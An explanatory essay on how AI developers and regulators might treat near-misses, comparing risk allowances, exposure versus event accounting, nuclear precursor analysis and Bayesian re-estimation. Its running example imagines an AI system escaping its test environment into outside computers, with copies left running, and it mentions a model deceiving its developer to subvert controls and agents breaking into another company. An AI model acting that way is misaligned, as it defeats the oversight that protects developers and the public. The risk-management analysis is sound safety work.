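# Three responses to an AI near-miss: counting it against a risk allowance, raising the risk estimate, or lowering the accepted risk

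## Near-misses, risk estimates, tolerances and allowances

A near-miss is an event that could have led to a specified catastrophe but did not, either by chance or because a remaining safeguard held. Aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and several other industries collect reports of near-misses because they are far more common than disasters and people can learn from them. Developers of advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, now face near-misses too. How they should respond depends on three quantities that people easily confuse: how probable the catastrophe is, what probability of it society will accept, and how much of that accepted probability past activity has used up.

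### What counts as a near-miss

Whether an event is a near-miss depends on the catastrophe in question. Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network, copies some customer records and leaves without noticing that the same network controls a chemical plant. The data theft is complete, but the intrusion is also a near-miss for a toxic release that kills hundreds of people, and only luck prevented that release. The intrusion would still be a near-miss if a safeguard had prevented the release instead, such as a monitoring program that cut the connection before the intruder reached the plant's controls.

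*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case of this kind. The paper assesses ten AI incidents against eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for an international response. One incident was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Judged only by the harm that followed, it would have seemed minor, rating 2 to 3 on a scale where 4 is severe and 5 is catastrophic. If someone had exploited the exposure, the rating could have been 4 or 5.

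Whether an event counts as a near-miss also depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A foiled attack that could have killed 70 people and damaged little property is a near-miss under California's threshold but not under xAI's. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and whether that was a near-miss likewise depends on which catastrophe one has in mind.

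Work on AI incident reporting mostly defines a near-miss in relation to harm in general. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on reporting systems in nine American industries to set out a life cycle for incidents. It starts with a hazard, a condition of the system such as a flaw in a model. When the hazard meets an outside environment, a situation arises in which an incident can happen. The incident is either a harm event or a near-miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw that nobody has triggered is therefore not a near-miss.

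Their definition sorts events by whether any harm occurred, so the chemical-plant intrusion would count as a harm event because records were stolen. Defining a near-miss relative to a named catastrophe avoids this, because the same event can then be a harm event for one outcome and a near-miss for another. Both should be recorded.

Definitions in laws and databases differ more sharply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that some, including most of those written for policy, require actual harm, while broader ones also cover potential harm.

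| Definition | Does an event without harm count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports | Yes, it includes an alleged "near harm event" |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public collection | Yes, if the event "potentially causes harm" |
| OECD, an intergovernmental body: "AI incident" | No |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | No, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
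| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | In one case: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and materially raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California |

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's incident monitor has a separate category, "AI hazard", for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. This category is broader than near-misses, because a "circumstance" can be a standing weakness that has never come close to hurting anyone. In practice, the monitor's filters also let through accounts of potential vulnerabilities.

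*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, distinguishes safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security reports therefore need more information about the attacker. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, the agent is the attacker, and it is unclear whether a safety or a security report should record how close the event came to something worse.

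These differences determine which near-misses a regulator hears about. Gomez and colleagues object to rules that wait for confirmed harm, because a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were stolen, and never learn what happened next. But a framework that covers near-misses can still exclude one. Their ten cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they label a near-miss for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They excluded it under their own criteria because it needed no international response. Their near-miss criterion depends on whether a closely averted incident revealed a failure that affects other systems or countries, not on how close the incident came to happening.

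The conditional probability of catastrophe measures how close an event came to catastrophe. It is the probability that an event of a given kind, once begun, ends in catastrophe. It might be one in two for a breach that has passed every safeguard except one unreliable alarm, and one in a million for a breach that trips the first of five independent alarms. None of the definitions in the table sets a minimum probability, so an organisation could call almost any malfunction a near-miss, or almost none.

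Getting the records right matters because near-misses supply most of the data. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Those ratios come from medicine and may not apply to AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI, so nobody can yet check whether they do.

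### The risk estimate and the tolerance

A risk estimate is the probability of catastrophe that the available evidence supports. It is a judgement of fact, so it can be wrong and should change with new evidence.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts produce a risk estimate. They first build scenarios that trace the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm. They then assign a likelihood and a severity to the steps, using data where it exists and structured expert judgement where it does not. Naming the catastrophe in advance roughly fixes its severity, leaving analysts to estimate its probability.

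For AI this work is at an early stage, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Touzet and colleagues complain that most public attempts to estimate risk only measure what a model can do. A score on a test of hacking skill is an input to a risk model, but turning it into a probability of catastrophe requires further assumptions about who would use the skill, against which targets, and past which defences.

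A tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe that the people entitled to decide will accept over a stated period. It is a value judgement that evidence about benefits and harms can inform, but two people who agree on every fact about an AI system may still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

Older industries have written down their risk tolerances. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one in 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

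AI developers have published nothing comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored almost all of them below 10% on defining a risk tolerance; the exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI's figure of one hundred deaths, for example, specifies a severity but no maximum acceptable probability.

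Developers mostly have capability thresholds instead, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. These are levels of performance that trigger extra protective measures. A capability threshold is a proxy threshold, meaning a limit on something measurable that stands in for a limit on risk. It can be useful because a developer can measure a test score but cannot directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. However, the same score can correspond to very different risks, depending on the threats outside the laboratory.

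People disagree about who is entitled to set a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, argue that regulators should do it through democratically legitimate processes, as happens in aviation. Until then, they want developers to state their own tolerances openly, because a developer that chooses its safeguards has already chosen a level of risk, even if outsiders can't tell what it is. Their glossary allows for both arrangements, defining risk tolerance as what "society or AI developers" will accept. These are not equivalent, because a company that accepts a risk of catastrophe does so largely on behalf of people who were never asked.

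Fact and value are also harder to separate in practice than on paper, because analysts choose which scenarios to include and can build in caution. Touzet and colleagues contrast deterministic safety analysis, in which analysts deliberately assume bad conditions and check whether the system copes, with probabilistic analysis, in which they try neither to overstate nor to understate the risk. If analysts raise a probability to be safe, they make part of the decision about tolerance within the estimate. Anyone who then compares that estimate with a strict tolerance is being cautious twice, possibly without knowing it. The comparison makes sense only if the estimate is a best guess, with its uncertainty stated separately.

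### The tolerance as a budget

The aviation limit caps a rate. Every flight-hour has to meet it, so a safe decade does not entitle an airline to a dangerous year. A tolerance can also be a total that activity gradually uses up. Campos and colleagues suggest that once society has set a quantitative tolerance for AI risk, it can be viewed as a risk "budget" that developers may "spend" as they build models.

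In Campos and colleagues' account, the developer divides the risk budget among the capabilities it wants to develop, each of which has its own scenarios of harm. A company focusing on coding might assign a larger share to AI-enabled cyberattacks, with experts advising on the split based on the expected benefits. The developer then turns each share into a pair of measurable conditions, one on the model's capabilities and one on the safeguards. In their fictional example, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of a given amount of economic damage below 1% a year. If it cannot reach that level, development stops until it can.

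They concede that current methods can hardly establish such links between test scores and probabilities. But a risk budget needs only a total, a way to estimate how much each activity uses, and a rule that the sum must stay within the total, so it doesn't depend on those links.

Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide the total differently. *CENTRY*, their proposal for monitoring AI systems while they operate, sets risk budgets for a system's datasets, hardware and models. It measures risk as expected harm (the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability) and treats the total as approximately the sum of the three parts. Banerjee and Raju warn that this is a working convention, since the parts interact and observers may be unable to tell from behaviour alone which one is responsible.

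Campos and colleagues divide their risk budget over capabilities, and Banerjee and Raju divide theirs over components. But a near-miss happens when a programme has already been running for some time and may continue, so the natural division is over time. Campos and colleagues' framework expresses tolerances per year but has no rule for counting a near-miss against the budget.

A tolerance spread over the life of a programme becomes an allowance, a quantity that risky activity uses up. The amount left at any point is the tolerance minus the risk already booked, meaning recorded as used.

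The risk to count against the allowance is the hazard rate multiplied by the exposure, at least while the probabilities are small. Exposure is the time or activity during which the catastrophe could happen, whether or not anything goes wrong, and the hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of exposure. Aviation measures exposure in flight-hours and the nuclear industry in plant-years. The right unit for AI is less obvious. Calendar years are simple, but a developer that runs ten times as many agents as it did last year has presumably increased its exposure, which a count of years would not reflect.

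A risk allowance is harder to track than a household budget. A bank statement shows how much money has been spent, but the risk counted against an allowance is an estimated probability, and nothing visible happens when a programme uses up the allowance. If the estimate is wrong, the record of how much allowance remains is wrong too.

### Three ways to respond

After a near-miss, a developer or regulator can count the event against the allowance, as part of the risk society had already agreed to bear. It can instead raise the risk estimate, reasoning that the event showed the hazard was greater than its analysts had assumed. Or those entitled to set the tolerance can lower it, accepting less risk from then on even if the estimate was right.

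All three responses may lead to the same action, such as a pause in training or a delayed release, but for different reasons. An example with numbers makes the differences easier to see.

### A running example

In this invented example, a society permits a ten-year programme of advanced AI development and tolerates a 2% probability of catastrophe over the whole ten years. A catastrophe here means that an AI system escapes its developer's control and causes mass casualties.

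The developer's analysts model the path to it in two steps. First comes a serious breach, in which an AI system gets out of its test environment and into outside computers. They put the frequency of such breaches at 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. Then the breach has to go all the way. They put the conditional probability of catastrophe at 0.02, so that one serious breach in fifty would end in disaster and the remaining safeguards, or luck, would stop the other forty-nine. The hazard rate is the product of the two:

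0.1 breaches a year × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or 0.2% a year

At that rate, ten years of operation use up the 2%. The precise probability over ten years is 1.98%, because adding the yearly figures double-counts cases in which catastrophes occur in more than one year, but the difference is too small to matter. The example assumes that the amount of activity stays the same from year to year, so that each year carries the same risk.

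After four years without a serious breach, the developer has still counted 0.2% against its risk allowance for each year, because the catastrophe could have happened in any of them.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tolerance for the ten-year programme | 2.0% |
| Hazard rate | 0.2% a year |
| Booked after four years | 0.8% |
| Allowance left | 1.2% |
| Further years that this covers | 6 |

On paper the programme is exactly on course: six years remain, and the allowance covers six.

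Then, in the first serious breach, an AI system escapes its test environment and reaches another company's computers before the last safeguard stops it. Nobody dies, and the damage costs little to repair. The developer's remaining risk allowance is still 1.2%, its risk model still assumes one breach every ten years and a one-in-fifty chance of disaster, and society's tolerance is still 2%. Which of these numbers, if any, should change?

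## Counting the near-miss as risk already used

Counting a near-miss against the risk allowance doesn't change the risk estimate or the accepted risk. It can change only the amount of risk recorded as used, and whether that amount should change depends on how the developer has recorded used risk since the programme began.

### Three ways to keep the account

In exposure accounting, the developer counts the hazard rate against the risk allowance for every unit of activity. In the running example, 0.2% a year added up to 0.8% after four years. A serious breach, such as an AI system escaping, adds nothing to this total, because each year's 0.2% already included the chance that a breach would happen and lead to catastrophe.

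In event accounting, the developer counts risk only when something goes wrong, and the amount it counts is the probability of catastrophe given that event. Four years without an incident would use none of the ten-year allowance of 2%, and the breach would then use all of it.

In outcome accounting, the developer counts only actual failures. Google's engineers manage the reliability of online services this way, using an "error budget". If Google wants a service to answer 99.9% of requests, and the service receives a million requests a month, its monthly budget is 1,000 failures. A server that nearly crashes but keeps answering uses none of this budget. While some of the budget remains, developers may release new features, which tend to cause failures. Once failures have used it up, they hold back releases and work on reliability.

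| Method | Booked just before the breach | Booked just after | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure accounting | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Event accounting | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Outcome accounting | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

Error budgets work because the failures are frequent and Google can bear each one. Engineers see hundreds a month and can work out the true failure rate from the count. For a catastrophe, the outcome account would stay at zero until the disaster, then jump to 100%, or fifty times the tolerance. NASA's managers were reassured by a similar record before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because earlier flights had returned safely with damaged O-ring seals.

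Even after decades of operation, the nuclear industry learns little about safety from outcomes alone. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five accidents that damaged a reactor core at commercial power stations in about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year). That is one accident per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Experts also disagree about whether to count the three Fukushima meltdowns separately and whether to include Chernobyl. If the true rate were one per 100,000 reactor-years, there would have been an 86% chance of no such accident in 15,000 reactor-years. A clean record would therefore have been very weak evidence of how safe the reactors were, and no AI developer has close to 15,000 years of experience.

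### Why exposure and event entries must not be added

Exposure accounting and event accounting give very different figures after the breach, but they measure the same risk. The analysts expected 0.1 serious breaches a year, or 0.4 over four years. Under event accounting each breach costs 2%, so the expected total is 0.4 × 2% = 0.8%, which is exactly the exposure figure. In general:

expected number of events × conditional probability of catastrophe = hazard rate × exposure

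Wheatley and colleagues give the nuclear version of this. To calculate the expected number of core-damage accidents, analysts multiply the probability of each possible starting event by the probability that it then leads to core damage, and add up the results. If they have observed many reactors for a long time, they can drop the first factor and add up the conditional probabilities of core damage for the events that did happen. More common kinds of event appear more often in that sum, so it already accounts for their frequency.

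The agreement holds only on average. Suppose many societies ran the same four-year programme, with breaches occurring independently at the assumed rate. About 67% would have no breach and record no risk, about 27% would have one and record 2%, and about 6% would have two or more and record at least 4%. All would have run the same risk. Event accounting removes the effect of luck on how each breach ends, but not on how many breaches occur. Exposure accounting removes both effects, and outcome accounting removes neither.

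A developer that adds the 2% risk from the breach to the 0.8% it has already counted for four years of operation counts the same risk twice, because the 0.8% already includes the risk from breaches that might happen. It can count either the expected risk as time passes or the risk from each breach that occurs, but not both. Adding the two entries gives 2.8%, which would put the developer over its tolerance and end the programme. On average, a developer that counted both would record 1.6% over four years, double the risk it had actually run.

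The opposite error, never counting any risk as used, is easier to miss. A developer could record nothing in years without incidents, saying that it uses event accounting, and then record nothing for the breach, saying that the charge for ordinary operation already covers breaches. To prevent this, the developer has to choose a method before the programme starts and keep to it.

Exposure accounting gives a steady figure that a developer can plan around, but its accuracy depends on a modelled hazard rate. Event accounting can pick up dangers that the modellers didn't think of. Wheatley and colleagues report that 30% of the non-negligible nuclear near-misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010 fell outside the regulator's own risk models. However, event accounting needs complete reporting, because unreported breaches don't count against the allowance. It also needs a large number of events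 to average out chance. It can work tolerably well with dozens of reactors, but a single AI developer that expects one serious breach a decade would record no risk used for years and then use its whole allowance in one event. Exposure accounting suits that developer better, provided that somebody outside the company checks the hazard rate.

### When a near-miss does call for a new entry

Exposure accounting covers only the activity whose risk the analysts estimated. If the developer did something else, it ran a risk that nobody counted, and it should add an entry for that risk.

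Suppose engineers switched off a monitoring system that the analysts had counted on for three months in the fourth year, and that without it one serious breach in five would end in catastrophe, instead of one in fifty. At 0.1 serious breaches a year, the hazard rate for those months was 0.1 × 0.2, or 2% a year, which comes to 0.5% over three months. The developer had already counted 0.05% for that period at the normal rate, so it now adds the difference, 0.45%.

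The 0.45% counts against the developer's risk allowance whether or not a breach happened while the monitoring was off, because it covers the risk created by the gap in monitoring. A breach may be how everyone finds out about that gap. If the developer counted the 0.45% and then added 20% for a breach that happened during those months, it would again be counting the same risk twice.

Other departures from the conditions assumed in the risk estimate work the same way. A developer might run more agents than the analysts assumed, or give them access to systems that the risk model left out. A near-miss can also create new risk. If copies of an escaped AI system are still running on outside computers a month later, the developer is running a risk that a model of brief, contained breaches did not cover, and it should keep counting that risk against the allowance until someone has shut the copies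 down.

All these cases differ from one in which the developer did exactly what the analysts had assumed, but the analysts had set the hazard rate too low. In that case, the analysts would correct the rate and restate the past entries as part of re-estimation.

### How the American nuclear regulator analyses near-misses

The nuclear industry has the most experience of event accounting. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how it began. In 1978 a committee reviewing the first large study of reactor risk recommended that analysts use the study's methods to examine real operating events. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979, and that summer the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. In this programme, a precursor is a recorded event or condition that forms part of a path to core damage, an accident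 in which a reactor's fuel overheats because the plant can no longer cool it.

American law requires operators to report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the terms of their licence. The commission keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, and the penalties for hiding an event are severe, so Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. The later steps depend on these reports.

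Reviewers first screen the reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the criteria for keeping a report, which include an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of outside electricity and the failure of a safety system. A reviewer can also keep any other event that he or she judges, from experience, could have led to core damage. Screening removes about 85% of reports. In 2016, according to the Commission, operators filed 352 reports, reviewers screened out 289, and analysts examined the other 63. Eleven of those were precursors.

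Analysts can dismiss many of the remaining cases with a quick calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives the example of a failed fuse that kept an emergency cooling system at the Browns Ferry plant out of service for about 31 hours. Even assuming that nobody could have restored the system in that time, the probability of core damage rose by only one in 10 million, so the event did not count as a precursor.

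The remaining cases get a full analysis, and there are two kinds. In the first kind, something happened that the plant had to respond to, such as a loss of outside power. Analysts calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage, which the commission calls the conditional core damage probability. They treat whatever failed during the event as failed, but give whatever worked its usual chance of failing, so that luck is "treated probabilistically, not with absolute certainty", in the commission's words.

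Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, work through a case in which a plant lost its outside electricity supply. On the most likely path to core damage:

- the operators fail to restore the supply in time, with a probability of 0.34;
- the backup pumps that feed water to the steam generators also fail, with a probability of 0.00027;
- the operators do not use the one remaining way of cooling the core, with a probability of 1, because they had no procedure for it.

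Multiplying these gives about 0.00009, or one in 11,000. The analysts do the same for the less likely paths and add the results.

If a piece of safety equipment was out of order but nothing happened that required it, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Cottrell and colleagues give the example of a seven-and-a-half-hour fault in the circuits that start a plant's emergency power. The chance of losing outside power in that time was about 0.000024, and the chance of core damage, given the fault, was about seven in 10 million. They then repeated the calculation as if everything had worked and subtracted the result, so that the plant's ordinary risk would not count as part of the precursor. The same subtraction turned 0.5% into 0.45% in the monitoring example.

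When an event involves both an emergency shutdown and a fault that was already there, analysts calculate a figure for each, and the programme records the higher one instead of the sum.

The result determines how the commission classifies the event:

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or more | Precursor |
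| 1 in 10,000 or more | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor, which the commission reports to Congress |

The one exception at the lower end is that the commission uses a higher cut-off at some plants for events that the plant had to respond to, so that routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked don't fill the list. The breach in the running example has a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe, which would be twenty times the cut-off for a significant precursor.

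The commission has also used the top category as an allowance, with a strategic goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1999). Congress and the public can easily check an allowance counted in events. But it is crude, because an event with a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage uses up as much of it as an event with a one-in-twenty chance, and a hundred events just below the cut-off use up none.

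### The yearly index

The commission tracks the total from year to year with an index that applies event accounting to the whole industry. To calculate it, the commission adds up the probabilities of all the precursors in a year and divides the sum by the number of reactor-years of operation.

Long-lasting faults complicate the sum. The 2017 report gives the example of a fault that inspectors find in June 2011 and trace to a design change in September 2007. The index includes its probability in each year from 2008 to 2011, so finding the fault raises the figures for earlier years. Of the 99 precursors between 2008 and 2017 that involved faulty equipment without an emergency, 24 had existed for at least ten years, and ten of those dated from the plant's construction. An AI developer that kept an event account would presumably have the same trouble with a weakness in its test environment that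 nobody noticed for several generations of models.

The commission found 13 precursors in 2017. The highest probability among them was about one in 12,500, for failed power supplies that disabled an emergency generator at the Vogtle plant for 49 days. The index had shown a statistically significant decline over both the previous ten years and the previous twenty. The commission took this as a sign that its oversight was working.

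A few events account for much of that fall, however. Of the 295 precursors the programme recorded between 1998 and 2017, the twenty worst made up 64% of the total probability. One of them, a group of simultaneous defects at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, made up 21%. No later event up to 2017 reached the significant category. One plant contributed a fifth of the total even though the industry had about a hundred reactors, so a regulator of a handful of AI developers should expect its own event account to fluctuate much more.

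### Do summed precursors overstate the risk?

The sum behind the index can also serve as an estimate of core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year, and the programme's early reports used it this way. For 1969 to 1979 the estimate was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident every four or five years in a fleet of a hundred reactors. For 1980 and 1981 it was 1.6 per 10,000, or about one every sixty years in the same fleet. Critics in the industry thought the method exaggerated the frequency because the analysts used standard diagrams of how accidents unfold, which left out backup features that particular plants had.

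Cottrell and colleagues themselves say that their estimate is biased, and they explain one way in which it can come out too high. Suppose that plants lose outside power 1,000 times and the backup pumps fail on five of those occasions. In those five cases the analysts treat the pumps as failed, with a probability of 1. In the other 995 the pumps worked but might not have, so the analysts give them their average failure rate, which is five in 1,000. The number of pump failures in the whole calculation is then:

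5 + (995 × 0.005) = 9.975

The analysts count five real failures as almost ten, because they add each one to the sum directly and then again through the average they apply to all the other cases.

How much this inflates the result depends on why the pumps failed. If the failures had nothing to do with the loss of power, the count can be up to twice what it should be. If the same badly trained maintenance crew had damaged both the power supply and the pumps, the risk on those five occasions was higher than the average, and the count is more accurate.

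The estimate can also be too low. Cottrell and colleagues point out that plants did not have to report some kinds of event. Their method also gave no weight to accidents that had not begun to happen anywhere, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe.

Wheatley and colleagues note that the sum can also overcount when it includes a real accident. The commission gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1 because core damage did occur. But the relief valve that stuck open there might have closed, so the same starting event would not always have damaged the core. If analysts count near-misses by how likely they were to become accidents, they should count actual accidents the same way instead of entering them as 1.

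The programme moved away from these estimates. Sattison notes that the reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no average frequency and instead listed how many precursors fell into each probability band. He also warns against reading overall trends in risk from the series, because the commission kept changing its selection rules and models. The commission later compared its index with the core damage frequencies that plant risk models predicted, but by 2017 it had stopped, explaining that the comparison was widely considered inappropriate. Statisticians have proposed other ways of turning precursors into a frequency. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares three of them with the simple sum, using events from 1990 to 1993.

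Wheatley and colleagues still defend the sum as a rough check. They find that it fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. Its recent values support the plant models' own estimates, which are below one in 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps as low as one in 100,000. This agreement is some reassurance that the sum is not wildly wrong, but the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model as the estimates, so the two would tend to agree even if the models shared a mistake.

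A bias of a factor of two hardly matters for ranking events and finding weak points, because it affects most events in a similar way. But it matters a great deal for an allowance, because a regulator that subtracts a sum of conditional probabilities from a 2% tolerance needs the sum to be right in absolute terms. Even after more than forty years, the nuclear industry does not claim that its sums are this accurate.

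### A proposed account for AI systems

AI has no equivalent of the precursor programme, but Banerjee and Raju propose a way to keep a risk account automatically. Their monitoring framework, CENTRY, runs continuously alongside an AI system. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far the actual behaviour departs from the prediction. It then identifies the most probable source of the difference, whether data, hardware or model, and updates its estimates of the risk from each. If a component's estimated risk is too high, CENTRY restricts how the AI system may use that component.

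Banerjee and Raju use a form of exposure accounting, because they measure risk as expected harm, which includes everything that might have happened. A near-miss would appear as a large gap between predicted and actual behaviour, not as a separate deduction from the risk allowance. If CENTRY traced the gap to a lasting problem, the estimated risk would rise from then on.

Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI system under CENTRY's control stays within its risk budget, both over a fixed period and in the long run. However, CENTRY cannot observe the probability of harm. It infers ratings for the components from the system's behaviour, and the proofs are useful only to the extent that those ratings track real harm. Engineers could test this against experience for ordinary faults, but for a catastrophe that has never happened they would need something like the nuclear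 industry's conditional probabilities. The paper demonstrates the method on an illustrative example, so its numbers are not estimates of how dangerous any real system is.

### Should risk that people have survived still count?

All of this assumes that past risk is worth tracking. The main objection is that risk matters only while it lies ahead. The programme ran for four years without causing a catastrophe, so the catastrophe that the 0.8% referred to can no longer happen. The remaining decision is about next year, and if a year of AI development was worth a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in the first year, it should be worth the same in the fifth and the eleventh. On this view, past risk, like money already spent, should not affect what the developer does next, and it may as well start again with a full allowance.

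The objection is right about future risk. If the risk estimate is correct, the next six years carry a 1.2% chance of catastrophe, regardless of what happened in the first four.

But the society in the example set its 2% limit on the whole ten years, before they began, rather than on next year's risk. One can think of this as a promise to the people exposed that, in return for the programme going ahead, the total chance that it kills them will stay below 2%. The developer can keep that promise only by counting the risk it took in the years that went well. If it resets to a full allowance after every stretch without a catastrophe, it will in effect continue until something goes wrong. At 0.2% a year, that means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over fifty years and 18% over a century, which nobody agreed to.

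The effect is stronger when each step carries more risk. Suppose developers release 100 AI models one after another, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and treat every release as a new decision. The chance of getting through all 100 releases without a catastrophe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 63%, although nobody accepted a risk above 1% for any single release.

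Someone who favours resetting could accept this arithmetic and argue that if each model's benefits justify a 1% risk, the whole series justifies a 63% risk, because every step was worth taking for the people who had got that far. This is consistent, but they would have to say openly that they accept a 63% chance of catastrophe in exchange for 100 models. Many people who would accept the first 1% would refuse the series. They then have to turn down some of the models, even though each one, taken alone, looks no worse than those before it. With an allowance, they know when to stop because they set the total risk before making the individual decisions.

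The promise also shows why developers cannot each have a separate allowance equal to the full tolerance. If ten companies each had a 2% allowance and used all of it, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 18%. The people exposed care about the total, so the companies would have to divide one allowance among them.

Past risk does not count forever, though. The tolerance in the example covers ten years, after which society may decide to permit another 2% for the next ten. This differs from a developer resetting its own account, because the people entitled to set the tolerance would be making the decision, and they could consider the combined risk of about 4% first.

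The length of the period therefore matters as much as the percentage. A limit of 0.2% a year allows about 2% over a decade, but because it resets every year, it puts no ceiling on the total. Someone who wants to protect people over their lifetimes should set the limit over roughly a lifetime, or at least work out what the yearly figure adds up to.

If the allowance is a promise about the risk of catastrophe that people are exposed to, the developer in the running example should leave its account at 0.8%. People would have been exposed to that risk over the four years whether or not the breach happened. Neither the breach nor surviving it changes the total, as long as the developer stayed within the conditions the analysts assumed and their estimate of 0.2% a year was right.

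## Treating the near-miss as evidence that the hazard was underestimated

The developer in the running example has counted 0.8% against its allowance because its analysts put the hazard rate at 0.2% a year. The breach is the first event that could show whether they were right. Re-estimation means changing the risk estimate, or the model behind it, because of what an event showed. It concerns only facts, so the society that set the 2% tolerance may leave it unchanged, but the developer may still have to stop years earlier than planned.

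### How surprising the breach was

An event is evidence against a model only so far as the model made that event improbable. The analysts' rate implies 0.4 serious breaches over four years. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for independent events at a steady rate, turns that into probabilities. The chance of at least one breach, for example, is 1 − e^−0.4:

| Serious breaches in four years | Probability if the analysts were right |
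|---|---|
| At least one | 33% |
| At least two | 6% |
| At least three | 0.8% |

A single breach is therefore weak evidence that the analysts were wrong, whereas three would be hard to explain away.

The breach counts against the analysts' model only if some rival model makes it more probable. Improbability alone is not enough, because every model makes a breach at that particular minute extremely improbable. The rate that best fits one breach in four years is one every four years. Under that rate, the chance of exactly one breach in four years is 37%, against 27% under the analysts' rate, so the count alone can favour a rival by a factor of at most 1.4. The count is also evidence against the more alarming view that breaches happen once a year on average, since the chance of exactly one in four years would then be only 7%. If there had been three breaches in those four years, the best-fitting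 rate would have made that count about 31 times as probable as the analysts' rate does.

A count of breaches also leaves out how far each one got. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh point out that a sequence of events stopped late, close to the accident, was more dangerous than one stopped early. Suppose the analysts' one-in-fifty chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe came from two safeguards, an alarm that misses one breach in ten and an emergency shutdown that fails one time in five. If the breach got past the alarm and only the shutdown stopped it, the analysts should ask how likely such a breach was under their model. They expected 0.04 breaches that the alarm would miss in four years, so the chance of seeing one was about 4%. The breach is therefore fairly strong evidence against the model, even though it looked ordinary as a count.

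### Updating the estimate

Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to combine an earlier estimate with new evidence. They have to state both the earlier estimate and how much evidence it should count as.

For a rate, such as breaches per year, the usual tool is a Gamma distribution. Gamma(1, 10) has a mean of 0.1 a year and carries about as much weight as one breach in ten years of watching. For a probability, such as the chance that a breach ends in catastrophe, the usual tool is a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 49) has a mean of 0.02 and carries about as much weight as fifty past breaches, one of which ended in catastrophe. To update either one, the analysts add what they have since observed:

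| Quantity | Before | New evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious breaches a year | Gamma(1, 10), mean 0.100 | One breach in four years | Gamma(2, 14), mean 0.143 |
| Conditional probability of catastrophe | Beta(1, 49), mean 0.0200 | One breach, no catastrophe | Beta(1, 50), mean 0.0196 |
| Hazard rate | 0.20% a year | | 0.28% a year |

The hazard rate is again the product of the two means, and it has risen by 40%.

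The four years matter as much as the breach. If they had passed without a breach, the breach rate would have fallen to 1/14, or 0.071 a year, and the hazard rate to 0.14%. Analysts who return to their model only when something goes wrong are likely to add the breach but leave out the four years, which would give a breach rate of 2/10 and a hazard rate of 0.39%, nearly double their starting estimate. If they do this after every incident, their estimates will drift upwards even when nothing is getting worse.

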